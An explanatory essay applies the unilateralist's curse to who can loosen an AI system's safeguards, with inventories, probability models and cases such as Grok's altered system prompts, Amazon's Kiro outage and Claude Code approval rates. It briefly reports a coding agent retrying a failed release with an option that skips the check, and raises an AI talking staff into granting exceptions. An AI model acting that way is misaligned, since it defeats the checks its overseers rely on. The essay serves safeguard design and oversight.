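# The unilateralist's curse when many people can loosen an AI system's safeguards

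## What the unilateralist's curse is and what it means to loosen a safeguard

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take an action too often when any member can take it alone. Suppose a company runs an AI system that isn't allowed to email people outside the company, and any of forty staff members can grant it an exception. A sales team asks for one so that the system can answer customers directly. Thirty-nine staff members think this is unwise, but the fortieth thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and grants the exception, so the system starts emailing customers.

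Nobody in this case meant harm, and the fortieth person might even be right. But the person with the most optimistic view of the exception decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of forty views is more likely than a typical one to be too optimistic. If requests like this keep coming, the company will grant more exceptions than it should, even if its staff are conscientious.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, gave the problem its name. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), defines a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whether or not the others cooperate. The outcome affects the whole group. In one of the paper's invented examples,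 which closely resembles the case of the forty staff, twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead.

In their argument, each person independently estimates what the action would contribute to the common good, and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the action is harmful, one person who overestimates it enough will bring it about, and each person added to the group makes such an overestimate more likely (a short formula gives the probability). If the action is good, an underestimate does almost no damage, because somebody else will probably go ahead anyway. So the group is biased toward acting, even when each person is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate.

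### Two cases from history

According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how to make a hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, and each had chosen to keep the method secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American political monthly, believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite. They pieced the mechanism together and published it, arguing that the benefit of publishing outweighed the help it might give to countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa.

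The government had tried to stop them. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred publication after weighing the two ways the court could go wrong. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that a mistake against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". The injunction lasted about six months, but it restrained only one of the parties able to act. Another newspaper then printed a letter from a man who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out a bomb design from public sources, without seeing the magazine's article. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive ran the article as its cover story in November 1979.

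Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication did harm on balance, and they offer the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a clearer example. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported some from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

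Later genetic work confirms Austin's part in this. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues analysed the genes of 187 rabbits from Australasia, Britain and France in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022). Of the 62 rabbits from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one stock, which they traced to the 24 animals that arrived in Melbourne for Austin on Christmas Day 1859. But they also cite records of more than 90 earlier importations to the mainland, at least 30% of which reportedly involved releases into the wild. Those earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, and they either died out or stayed near where people had put them. Austin's rabbits had wild ancestry, which probably helped them survive.

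People had been releasing rabbits in Australia for seventy years with little effect, so Austin wasn't a lone optimist doing what his neighbours had decided against. He also wanted rabbits to shoot rather than to serve the common good, and in that respect the editors of *The Progressive* fit the definition better. But the rabbits do illustrate, perhaps better than Bostrom and colleagues intended, that when many people are free to do something, they will do it in many different ways, and a long run of harmless attempts is poor evidence that the next will be harmless. A company whose last ninety exceptions to its safeguards caused no trouble is in roughly the same position as Australia in 1858, the year before Austin released his rabbits.

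### The winner's curse

The name echoes the "winner's curse", an older idea about auctions. Thaler (1988) traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. They had noticed that when they won an auction for an oil lease, they usually found less oil than they had hoped. A book extract in Fortune (2025) explains that they won the auctions in which their own geologists had been unusually optimistic.

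Thaler suggests a way to reproduce this in a classroom. The teacher fills a jar with coins, notes the total, and auctions the jar to the students. Very probably, the average bid will fall well short of the coins' value, because people are cautious with their money, but the winning bid will exceed that value. The winner can therefore overpay even when the group is too pessimistic on average.

Granting the exception has the same structure as winning an auction. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), a published reply, starts from the idea that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner paid too much. The fortieth member of staff, who grants the exception, is in the same position, because the other thirty-nine considered it and thought it would do more harm than good.

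Unlike bidders, who each want a good purchase for themselves, the people in a unilateralist situation want what is good for everyone but disagree about what that is. This also changes who is harmed by a mistake. An oil company that overpays loses its own money, so it has good reason to work out why, as Atlantic Richfield's engineers did. When a staff member wrongly grants an exception, the harm may fall on customers or colleagues, and the staff member may never hear of it.

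According to the Fortune extract, economists could prove that rational bidders would allow for the winner's curse, but real companies still fell into it. This is some reason to doubt that staff will allow for the unilateralist's curse without being asked. Bostrom and colleagues accordingly propose a "principle of conformity", under which people should allow for it.

### What the curse requires and what makes it worse

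The unilateralist's curse does not require selfishness. In the model everyone acts for the common good, so a company cannot escape the curse by hiring well-meaning people. Selfish people add another source of error, as Bostrom and colleagues point out in a note to the 2013 version of their paper, because what is good for the person who acts may be bad for everyone else.

The curse does not require anyone to be biased. In the model, errors in either direction are equally likely. If staff lean towards optimism, say because a launch date is close, the risk goes up, and even one person acting alone may well get it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues treat such optimism as a separate problem. A general lean towards caution could offset the curse for groups of a certain size, though they suspect such cases are rare. If mistaken approval remains possible at all, a large enough group will contain somebody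 who approves.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is roughly that if people are right more often than wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the group's average opinion gets closer to the truth as the group grows. The unilateralist's curse concerns the group's most favourable opinion, which gets further from the truth as the group grows. A company that adds forty competent people to a decision therefore improves its average judgment but worsens its most favourable one, and whether adding them is a help or a danger depends on which of those judgments determines the outcome.

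The curse is worse when an action is irreversible. If an AI system emails a customer list to a stranger, no one can undo the disclosure. The curse is milder when people can undo the action, but it remains because undoing it takes effort, the damage may come before anyone notices, and colleagues who disagree may keep reversing one another. For example, a muted alert is easy to switch back on, but doing so doesn't undo any harm that happened while it was off.

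Finally, the same structure works in reverse when any one person can block an action. The least favourable judgment then decides, and the group will do too few good things instead of too many bad ones. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues use as an example, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and Baldr stays in the underworld. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can similarly block a resolution. Some vetoes presumably reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest view that the resolution would do harm.

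This matters for AI systems because some loosenings are good. Suppose a hospital asks that its system stop refusing its doctors' necessary questions about drug overdoses. If each of forty people can veto the change, one nervous person can keep the doctors from getting answers. Similarly, if any of forty people can press a stop button, the most alarmed of them decides, and the system will stop too often. An organisation may accept that, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a harmful exception and is easier to undo. It would be less willing to accept it if the system dispatched ambulances, because a needless stop could delay urgent care.

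### Safeguards, loosening and tightening

A safeguard is any rule, setting, permission or check that limits what an AI system can do or keeps it under human oversight. Loosening a safeguard means weakening it, suspending it or granting an exception to it. Tightening one means strengthening it or stopping the system. Developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them in places such as banks or warehouses, both have many kinds of safeguards.

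| Safeguard | What it does | A loosening | A tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks requests and answers on dangerous subjects | Exempting one customer's account | Adding a subject to the blocked list |
| Access right | Sets which files, tools and networks the system can reach | Giving the system a password to the payments database | Making its access read-only |
| Monitoring alert | Warns a person when the system does something unusual | Muting the alert over a weekend because it keeps going off | Setting it to go off sooner |
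| Test before release | Holds back a new version until it passes | Waiving a failed test to meet a deadline | Adding a test |
| System prompt | Gives the system standing instructions before each conversation | Deleting the line that forbids legal advice | Adding a line that requires it to refer such questions to a person |

People who loosen safeguards in these ways rarely see themselves as making a decision about safety. Muting a noisy alert seems like housekeeping, and giving the system a password for the payments database may be the quickest way to finish an urgent job. System prompts are especially easy to change without much thought because they are ordinary text. According to Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, changing one can quickly alter a system's behaviour without a full update (Fortune, 2025).

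A case similar to the opening one happened in February 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of its chatbot, Grok, found a new line in the system prompt, which xAI makes public. The line told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In remarks that eWeek quotes, Babuschkin added that the employee had seen negative posts on X and that the company's code reviewers had missed the change. xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

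The new line is better described as a loosening than a tightening, even though it looked like a restriction, because it made an exception for two men to the way Grok otherwise used its sources. This account comes from the company, which had an obvious interest in blaming one employee. If it is accurate, the employee was in the position of the fortieth member of staff, except that nobody had asked the other thirty-nine. It also suggests that a formal review step does not guarantee that a second person has really judged the change.

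### Honest misjudgment and malice

In May 2025 Grok began giving answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review of prompt changes, and promised further checks. The company gave no names or details. VentureBeat could not tell whether the change was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or an experiment gone wrong.

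The unilateralist's curse explains how an organisation can keep making mistakes even when everyone involved means well. It does not cover saboteurs, who are not honestly misjudging the value of an exception and would not hold back on learning that thirty-nine colleagues disagree. An organisation needs other defences against them, such as vetting, logs that staff cannot alter, and investigation when something looks odd. A lock that stops a careless employee may also stop a spiteful one, but appeals to restraint and open discussion work only on people who share the organisation's aims. Those people include an employee whom a persuasive AI system has talked into granting an exception, whatever the system's own aims.

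## Listing everyone who can loosen a safeguard alone

The risk from the unilateralist's curse depends on how many people can loosen a safeguard without anyone else's agreement. This includes everyone who can do so in practice, whether or not the rules allow it. An organisation that counts only people with formal permission will usually undercount.

The list needs a separate entry for each safeguard, because the engineers who can mute an alert may have no access to a filter that blocks questions about making poisons. The filter's entry should name everyone who could switch it off tonight without speaking to anybody. The engineers who run the system can usually identify these people better than their managers can, but both will forget some. Whoever compiles the list should therefore check their answers against the system's access settings and its log of past changes, which may show who has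 made changes alone.

The comparison with the written rules should come only after this list is complete. Someone who starts from the rules will finish sooner, but tends to look for the people the rules mention and stop after finding them. The comparison may show that some people can switch off the filter although the rules forbid it. Others, such as a manager, may have the right on paper but no access, and they probably ask a colleague to make the change. If the colleague does so without giving it any thought, both belong on the list, because the manager can count on the colleague to obey and nothing stops the colleague from acting without the manager.

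### Where sole authority comes from

Formal decision rights are the easiest kind to find. The rules might let a product manager waive a failed test or let the head of security grant exceptions to the filter.

Technical permissions are what a person's account can actually do, and they often go further than anyone intended. People keep old access when they change jobs, and a hurried administrator may give a new colleague a ready-made role that allows far more than the job needs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had this problem in December 2025. The service that shows customers their cloud spending went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, resolve an issue on its own, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which summarises a Financial Times report. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using "a role with broader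 permissions than expected".

Amazon disputes much of the Financial Times report. It calls the interruption extremely limited, blames misconfigured access controls rather than AI, and denies that a second incident affected AWS. But the two accounts agree on what matters for an inventory. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack pointed out that it did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

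Emergency accounts let someone fix a fault without waiting for approval. They usually have wide permissions, and several people may share the password. An inventory should list everyone who knows the password or can look it up, rather than counting the account as one person.

People who can grant permissions are easy to leave off the list, because they may have no access to the safeguard itself. An administrator who can't edit the filter may still be able to join the group that can, and then edit it without anyone else's help. The same goes for anyone who can reset a colleague's password or turn off a rule that requires a second reviewer. Administrators can also give new people access at any time, so the list starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished.

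### Reviews that one person can get past

A review step should take people off the list, since a change then needs a second person's agreement. But someone changed Grok's system prompt alone in February 2025, and it happened again in May. An inventory that relied on xAI's review process would have found nobody able to do this.

In February the code reviewers missed the change. They may have approved it without noticing the new line, or they may never have looked at it. The employee had sole authority in either case. If a reviewer approves changes unread, everyone who can send changes to that reviewer belongs on the list. One way to check whether a reviewer reads changes is to submit a harmless one with an obvious mistake and see whether the reviewer rejects it.

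In May someone avoided the review altogether. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Besides the further checks on prompt changes, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

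Only the extra checks would shorten the list of people with sole authority. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change sooner, but the change still takes effect first. xAI already had some of this protection in February, when users could read the prompt and spotted the new line. Nolan reports that Babuschkin took this as a sign that "the system is working as it should". That is a fair defence when the harm is a few days of slanted answers, but it would not be if the new line had let Grok give out people's home addresses.

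### Approving an AI agent's requests

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code for a user, and many ask for permission before they act. The request is a safeguard, so a user who clicks "approve" grants an exception to it. Most exceptions are trivial, such as letting the agent run a test, but some are not. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its own coding agent, describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. A user who approved the retry would have waived the check, perhaps without realising it.

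How many people this adds to the list depends on whose permissions the agent has. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that AI tools there had the same permissions as the person operating them. Such an agent gives its user no new powers, but it can propose a change that the user then approves with a click. Other agents have their own accounts. If an agent's account can change the filter, every user of that agent can approve a filter change, including users who couldn't make the change themselves.

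Users can also loosen the requirement that an agent ask permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a request. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off entirely.

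In August Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Users see far fewer approval requests, but they can still leave auto mode with a keystroke, so the new default doesn't by itself take anyone off the list.

### What approval rates show about carelessness

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests, and in August it reported 97%. These rates alone can't show whether users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a user who reads every request and never makes a mistake will approve 99% of requests, and a user who reads nothing will approve 100%. Both rates are higher than the reported 97%.

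The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, since users may have become laxer or the agent may have started making more sensible requests. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. So users do push back when they have something readable to review, though they reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

A better measure is the share of harmful requests that users approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests, which suggests that people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

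Anthropic published this experiment to support auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so the result doesn't show that 86% of an organisation's staff would approve a dangerous request. But it does rule out explaining the 97% approval rate only by users checking what they approve and finding it safe.

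Surveys suggest the same thing, though respondents are describing their own habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overreached, a person had usually approved the action explicitly.

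An organisation's list should include its careful people, since they may also approve agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters because heavy users hear about more problems and also face more requests.

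Repetition seems to have a similar effect on code reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, although the submissions didn't get smaller, and reviewers put less effort into their comments. Over the same period, approval of code written by people fell. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than earned trust alone. Still, these reviewers were far more selective than Claude Code users, so people don't approve everything merely because an AI produced it.

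Some bad approvals aren't careless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of the 290 reports it covers partly to the user's review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, but 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

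### Signs of an incomplete list

The clearest sign that the list is incomplete is a loosening that nobody on it made. To catch one, somebody has to periodically compare the list with a log that records every change under a person's name. An entry under a shared emergency account doesn't show who made the change. Only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions, so those actions often leave no record that anyone checks.

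A public record can have gaps too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) confirms that xAI regularly publishes Grok's prompts. But when xAI blamed its system prompt for antisemitic posts by Grok in July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI quoted was missing from the published history. He attributed this to xAI updating the record by hand. Whatever the reason, nobody could have used that record to find out who added the line.

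Another bad sign is when an engineer turns out to have "broader permissions than expected", as at Amazon, because other people with the same role probably have them too. It is also a bad sign when outsiders notice a change first, as they did with Grok in February. A list that matches the written policy name for name was most likely copied from it.

### A worked inventory

The company that bars its AI system from emailing outsiders has a written policy that lets three people grant exceptions. Fifty-two people work with the system. A hypothetical inventory of who can loosen this one safeguard follows.

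| Source of sole authority | How one person could let the system email outsiders | People found | Not already listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal decision rights | Grant an exception under the policy | 3 | 3 |
| Technical permissions | Edit the mail settings or the system prompt | 11 | 9 |
| Emergency account | Sign in with the shared password and edit the settings | 8 | 4 |
| Right to give permissions | Join the group that can edit the settings | 5 | 2 |
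| Approval of an agent's requests | Approve the coding agent's request to edit the settings | 31 | 22 |
| Total | | | 40 |

The "people found" column adds up to 58, but many people appear in more than one row, so the company has to count distinct names instead. The last row has the most people because the coding agent works through its own account, which can edit the mail settings. Thirty-one people use the agent, and 22 of them have no other way to change those settings.

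Some of the forty will face the decision more often than others. Sales staff may ask the three official approvers for an exception every week, and those three will know what they are deciding. The 22 who approve code may never see such a request, but if one comes, it will probably be a single line among dozens they approve that day.

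## Estimating the chance that someone loosens a safeguard by mistake

The inventory gives the number of people who could, acting alone, let the system email outsiders. The risk also depends on how often each of them would mistakenly approve a harmful request. Bostrom and colleagues combine these two quantities in a short probability model.

### The model step by step

Suppose a sales team asks for an exception, and let V* be its true value to everyone it affects. V* is positive if the exception does more good than harm, and negative if it does more harm. Nobody knows V*, so each person makes an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error d that is independent of other people's errors. Each person grants the exception if their estimate is positive.

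Now suppose the exception is harmful, so V* is negative. A person will approve it only if their error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, that is, if d is greater than −V*. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the probability that one person makes a false approval is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The safeguard holds only if everyone refuses. One person refuses with probability 1 − p, and N people all refuse with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them approves is therefore

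P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which V* is −1 and the errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. One person has a 16% chance of approving, but the chance that at least one person approves is 58% with five people and 97% with twenty. They write that this chance passes 50% "for just four agents", but it is 49.9% with four and first passes 50% with five.

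If the exception is good instead (V* = +1), one person wrongly refuses it 16% of the time, but five people all refuse it only about once in 10,000 requests.

In the 2013 version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that P approaches 1 as the group grows unless p is exactly zero. That happens if errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. Some loosenings may be so obviously disastrous that nobody would approve them, however many people had the power to.

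### The team of forty

Anyone who has a figure for p can skip the bell curve and use the second formula. Suppose each of the forty people with sole authority has a 2% chance of approving a particular harmful request. The chance that at least one approves it is 55%. With only five such people, it would be 10%. The 2% is a round number chosen for illustration.

| People who consider the request | P if p is 16% | P if p is 2% |
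|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8% |
| 5 | 58% | 10% |
| 20 | 97% | 33% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 55% |

N is the number of people who consider the request, which may be smaller than the number on the list. If the sales team asks only the three official approvers, the risk is 6%. It rises to 55% if all forty people hear of the request, or if the sales team keeps asking until somebody agrees. A team that keeps asking may be acting in good faith, because a person who has heard "no" from one colleague may believe that another understands the case better.

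The risk grows with the number of harmful requests. If m different harmful requests arrive, and N people judge each one afresh, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × m). With p still at 2%, three harmful requests give forty people a 91% chance of at least one false approval and five people a 26% chance. After ten harmful requests, the chance for five people is 64%. A company that receives 200 requests a year, one in twenty of them harmful, will receive ten harmful requests in a year. Asking the same people about the same request again adds less risk, since most of them will repeat their answer.

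Mistakes also accumulated in a hospital system's security tests. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of fake phishing emails that UC San Diego Health sent its staff about once a month. Of 19,789 employees, 9.7% clicked the link in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. Clicking a link is a different mistake from approving an exception, but an attacker and a persistent requester each need only one person to make a mistake.

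### People who differ in leniency

If some people are more lenient than others, the formula multiplies their separate chances of refusing: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Suppose that 35 of the forty people are strict, with a p of 0.5%, and five are lenient, with a p of 12.5%. The average is still 2%, and the chance of a false approval rises only from 55% to 57%.

However, the risk depends heavily on who those five are. If the company took sole authority away from the 35 strict people, the risk would fall only to 49%. Taking it away from the five lenient people instead would cut the risk to 16%, even though 35 people could still act alone. So a short list isn't necessarily safe, and the people most eager to keep their access may well be the lenient ones.

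The phishing tests suggest that people differ in how easily they are fooled. Employees clicked on about 13% of the messages they received. If everyone had been equally easy to fool, roughly 64% would have clicked at least once and about 1% four times or more. Ho and colleagues report 56% and 3.5%, so the clicks were concentrated in fewer people, including one employee who clicked every time.

### People who make the same mistake

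Colleagues read the same documents and hear the same arguments, so their errors are rarely independent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, gives an example with two beliefs, each right 80% of the time. At least one is wrong 36% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 20% of the time if the two are always wrong together. Shared error makes it more common for both to be right or both to be wrong, and less common for exactly one to be wrong, which lowers the risk when a single mistake is enough to cause harm.

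To apply this to forty people, one can split each person's error into a shared part and a private part:

error = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × e

Everyone shares the same S, but each person has their own e. Both follow the standard normal distribution. ρ (rho) runs from 0, where people's errors are independent, to 1, where they all make the same error. The square roots keep the total error the same size, so p doesn't change as ρ changes. Li and Hai (2026) use this model in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They prove that when one approval is enough, the chance of approval falls steadily as ρ rises, and approaches p as ρ approaches 1. The table applies the model to forty people, each with a p of 2%.

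| ρ | Chance that at least one of forty approves | Independent people who would carry the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 14 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 7 |
| 1 | 2% | 1 |

Shared error lowers the risk under sole authority, because forty people who think alike amount to fewer than forty independent judges. This harmful request looks good to someone whose error favours it by at least 2.05 standard deviations. If errors are independent, the most favourable of forty averages about 2.2. If half of the error variance is shared, the most favourable private part averages only about 1.5, and the shared part has to supply the rest of the 2.05.

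*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) has a cruder model that is simple enough to work out by hand. With probability ρ everybody makes one common judgment, and otherwise everybody judges independently. If ρ is 0.5, the risk is half of 2% plus half of 55%, or about 29%. The two models define ρ differently, so their results needn't match exactly.

Li and Hai count the same effect as a drawback, because a good proposal also has fewer independent chances of finding a supporter. Shared error doesn't make anyone more careful, so a harmful request still attracts 0.8 false approvals on average. Usually nobody is fooled, but occasionally many people are fooled at once. When a loosening needs several approvals, this clustering makes a mistaken one more likely.

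The table also holds p fixed, but a common influence may change it. Suppose an approaching launch date makes people think more alike, so that ρ is 0.5, but also raises each person's p from 2% to 8%. The risk is then 56%, about the same as for forty independent people at 2%.

How much error real judges share has to be measured. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking code and verifying facts. Pairs of openly available models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. Repeated votes from the same model had a median ρ of 1.00, so an organisation that lets forty copies of one model approve requests has roughly one judge for this purpose. Its human staff might share much more or much less error than models from different families do.

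### Harm that can be undone, and harm that is very large

The formula gives the chance of a false approval, and multiplying that chance by the approval's cost gives the expected loss. If an uncorrected exception would cost a company $100,000, a 55% chance of granting it makes the expected loss about $55,000. If a colleague notices and reverses the exception after $5,000 of damage, the expected loss is under $3,000, even though the chance of the mistake is the same.

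That calculation assumes that being able to undo a change doesn't affect how people judge it. In the model, it may. With five people and errors of standard deviation 1, a harmful action with V* = −2 gets through 11% of the time. If the harm is halved, so that V* = −1, it gets through 58% of the time. The expected loss rises from 0.22 to 0.58 because the action is much easier to mistake for a good one. This happens only if people's errors stay as large as before. If the errors halve along with the harm, p stays the same and the expected loss halves. Being able to undo changes therefore helps most when staff still check them as closely as before.

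Armstrong argues that the curse is worse for very large, rare harms because, with little data to go on, people's conclusions depend heavily on their own models of the world and so differ more. For example, the chance that at least one of forty people judges an action with V* = −3 to be worthwhile is 5% if the standard deviation of their errors is 1, and 94% if it is 2. Letting any of forty people loosen a safeguard may therefore be quite safe for familiar requests, such as muting a noisy alert, but much less safe for a kind of access that nobody has given an AI system before.

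### Ways to estimate p

The easiest source to use is the organisation's own record of past requests. As with coding agents, the relevant figure is the share of harmful requests that a person approved. Calculating it requires identifying the harmful requests, including those that staff refused, but refusals often leave no record. Some harmful approvals also go unnoticed, which makes the estimate of p too low.

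If the record shows only whether anybody approved a request, one can solve the formula for p. Suppose half of the known harmful requests got past the team of forty. If errors are independent, p would be 1 − 0.5^(1/40), or about 1.7%.

A second method is to send staff harmful requests that look genuine and count how many they approve. The fake phishing emails tested people this way, as did the dangerous command that Anthropic put in its coding study, which about 86% of testers let through. The result depends heavily on the request. In the hospital tests, the click rate ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. An organisation that tests only with crude requests will underestimate the chance of a mistake, so it needs several kinds, including some as persuasive as the most persuasive requests it really receives.

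People should also not know which requests are tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the laboratory first studied how each section received its evidence so that the mock cases would look real. People from outside the section prepare them. In *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), Neuman, Hundl and colleagues give two reasons for hiding the tests. Examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and the usual tests are often too easy. A company copying the method would also need to make sure that approving a test request doesn't actually loosen any safeguards.

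The third method is blind re-review. Other staff separately judge past requests without seeing the original decision or who made it. If two people disagree about a request, at least one of them is wrong. Two people who each wrongly approve 2% of harmful requests, independently of each other, will disagree on about 4% of those requests. But the disagreement rate misses requests that both people wrongly approve, so it can make p look too low.

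Re-review gives some indication of how much error people share. Two independent people with a p of 2% would both approve the same harmful request only once in 2,500 times, so if they do it more often, they probably share a source of error. Li and Hai similarly estimated ρ from pairs of votes, but their estimates were unreliable for models that approved or rejected nearly everything. Error shared among careful staff is also hard to estimate, because they make too few mistakes to compare.

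### Estimates from a clean record

Suppose an organisation sends out 100 harmful test requests and its staff refuse them all. This doesn't show that p is zero, because there would still be about a 5% chance of 100 refusals in a row if p were 3%. The "rule of three" generalises this to n tests. If none of them produces a mistake, one can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n, because the probability of n tests without a mistake is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is close to 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, after seeing reports of new operations with no deaths.

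The Houston results show that a clean record can prove little. Neuman and colleagues report 143 comparisons of bullets or cartridge cases from different guns, with no false matches. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 2.1%. If each of forty people with sole authority had a p of 2.1%, the chance of at least one false approval would be 57%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the comparisons came from a few dozen cases and two examiners had to agree on each conclusion. The examiners also called 74% of these pairs inconclusive. Staff who passed every awkward request to somebody else would have an equally clean record, and we'd learn little from it about how they'd decide if they had to.

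Treating the upper limit as the best estimate would be a mistake, though, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They favour Bayesian estimates, which start from a prior (a judgment of how likely each value of p is before the tests) and revise it using the results. With no mistakes on record, the estimate depends heavily on which prior is used, even among priors that statisticians regard as neutral. Here are four ways to treat the 100 clean tests, assuming that all forty people have the same p and make errors independently.

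| Treatment of the 100 clean tests | Chance that one of forty approves |
|---|---|
| Take p to be 0%, the observed rate | 0% |
| Average over p, with a prior that favours values near 0 and 1 | 15% |
| Average over p, with a prior that makes all values equally likely | 28% |
| Take p to be 3%, the upper limit | 70% |

Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if calculated with the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% if calculated with a prior that drew on expert advice. The upper limit was meant to be cautious, but it made the danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues conclude that it is better to report the whole range openly than to build caution into one number.

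To be candid, a company might start from the results of similar teams and report a range for P, which it should expect to be wide. To be 95% confident that the chance of a false approval among forty people is below 5%, it would need about 2,300 tests without a false approval. With five people, it would need about 290. Reducing the number of people who can loosen the safeguard will usually be easier than proving that they are all this careful.

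### What the model leaves out

In the model, every approval is final. In practice, a later check may catch a false approval. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find such problems. Similarly, a false approval early in a release process may do no harm if a later test stops the release, but a password that works as soon as someone issues it goes through no later check.

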